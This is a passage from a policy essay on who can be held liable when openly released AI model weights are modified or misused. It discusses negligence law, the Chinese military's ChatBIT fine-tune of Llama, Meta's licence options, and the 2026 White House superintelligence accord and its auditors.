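Courts in some other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for changes it could have foreseen, and developers can foresee that people will remove refusals. Under the reasoning in *Liriano*, a developer might have to warn customers that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The warning would help the health-software company, but it would not stop a criminal.

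It is also unclear when American courts will treat an AI model as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims over the app's design and argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge did not decide whether either company was liable. The ruling is also a poor guide to open releases, because the mother alleged that Google was closely involved with the app, whereas a developer that publishes weights may never have heard of the companies that use them.

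Negligence depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed one well-known test as an inequality in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on retraining its model as an attacker would, and that acting on the results would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. P × L is $10 million, which is more than B, so skipping the test would be negligent. But P may be close to zero if the marginal risk of the release is low. A victim would also have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the injury, which is difficult when a criminal altered the model and then chose to misuse it.

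Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that somebody else's modification was to blame. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have gone further and required developers to take reasonable care over many modified copies of their models.

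Rules aimed specifically at AI developers do little for the patient. The EU can fine a developer under its AI Act, and California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but neither payment compensates the patient. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's law.

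### Llama and the Chinese military

Developers can also use licences to influence what happens after a release. Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama for military work anyway. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had described the project in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights to create ChatBIT, a system for answering questions and conversing on military subjects.

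ChatBIT's practical importance is doubtful. Its makers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The paper did not show that the army had put the system into service. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to plan electronic interference with an enemy's equipment.

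Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. It could have taken further steps:

- It could end the researchers' licence and demand that they delete the model, as the Llama 2 terms allowed. It had no way to check whether they obeyed.
- It could sue for breach of the licence. The terms named California's courts, whose judgments would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute. A copyright claim would face the further uncertainty about whether copyright covers weights at all.
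- It could ask websites to remove public copies of a derivative. This would not affect a private copy on an army computer.
- It could restrict its next model, which would penalise law-abiding users as well.

Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. Meta's licence gave the company no means of detecting them. Of the four abilities, two were present, since people could find out what had happened and who was responsible, but Meta had little power to demand an explanation or impose a remedy. A military laboratory that kept its work secret would not have faced any questions.

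A few days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, including for military purposes. Meta could grant this exception because it had written the restriction. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence does not ban military use, so a similar project based on that model would not break it.

### Meta's board and the White House accord

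In 2026, companies also promised that people other than their executives would review their safety decisions. Zuckerberg wrote in August that no one, including him, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. He said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint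 a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

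| Question | Meta's independent directors | Outside auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Meta's shareholders, with Zuckerberg controlling most of the votes | The company they audit |
| What can they see? | Not specified | Not specified, beyond their task of assessing the company's controls |
| Can they block a release? | They approve the criteria, but Meta has not said they can stop a release that fails them | No such power announced |
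| Do they publish their findings? | No promise to publish | No promise to publish; they report to a committee of the company's board |

Meta's plan could still have some effect. If the directors refused to approve weak criteria, executives would have to overrule them or replace them, and either step could become public. But Zuckerberg acknowledged in the essay that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". Its directors depend on his votes for their seats, so they are less independent than directors of a company with no controlling shareholder.

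According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the accord also gives companies until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, a month after they are supposed to have hired the auditors. It sets no date for finishing an audit. The auditors will judge whether controls work "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, and investors in listed companies can read the auditor's opinion.

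The accord calls for monitoring during deployment, but a company cannot monitor downloaded copies of an open model. As reported, the accord also does not require an audit before the company publishes the weights. Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it, so it does not cover Ergo, Qwen or Kimi.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the public more information than the accord does, because METR can publish its findings. If the accord's auditors had the same right, outsiders could at least see which problems a company knew about before it released a model. That record could also help an injured person prove negligence.

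### Does openness spread power or responsibility?

Zuckerberg believes that spreading AI widely restrains powerful institutions. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. He argued in the essay that people and organisations with competing interests keep one another in check, and that it would be most dangerous for leading developers to keep powerful models for themselves.

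Releasing weights openly can make it easier to hold a developer to account for its own claims and conduct. A company that is the only one with a model can decide who tests the model and what customers pay. It loses that control once the weights are public. After Meta released Llama 4, for example, outsiders compared the public model with Meta's customised version.

The argument is weaker when it comes to holding someone to account for a particular injury. Zuckerberg gives the example of courts becoming fairer when everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, but even an excellent lawyer needs to know whom to sue. He also wants developers to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Meta can do this for its own service, but not for a copy on someone's home computer.

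Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to an outcome. In the pharmacy example, the developer can blame the fine-tuning, the health-software company can say it never intended its model to give doses without a pharmacist's approval, the host can say it only rented out computers, and the pharmacy can say it relied on experts. Each statement may be partly true. Foster compares open release to outsourcing, in which a leading company leaves part of the work to businesses further down the chain. On that view, the developer can keep much of its influence over the market while other companies take on the work and legal risk of adapting its model.

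The law can reduce this problem without forbidding open releases. Under the EU's new directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies must then settle how much each pays. Better records would also help, and Casper and colleagues call for research into tracing where a model came from and how people have changed it. These measures would help the pharmacy's patient, who has at least one company to sue, but would do much less for the victim of someone who ran a private copy and left no trace of it.
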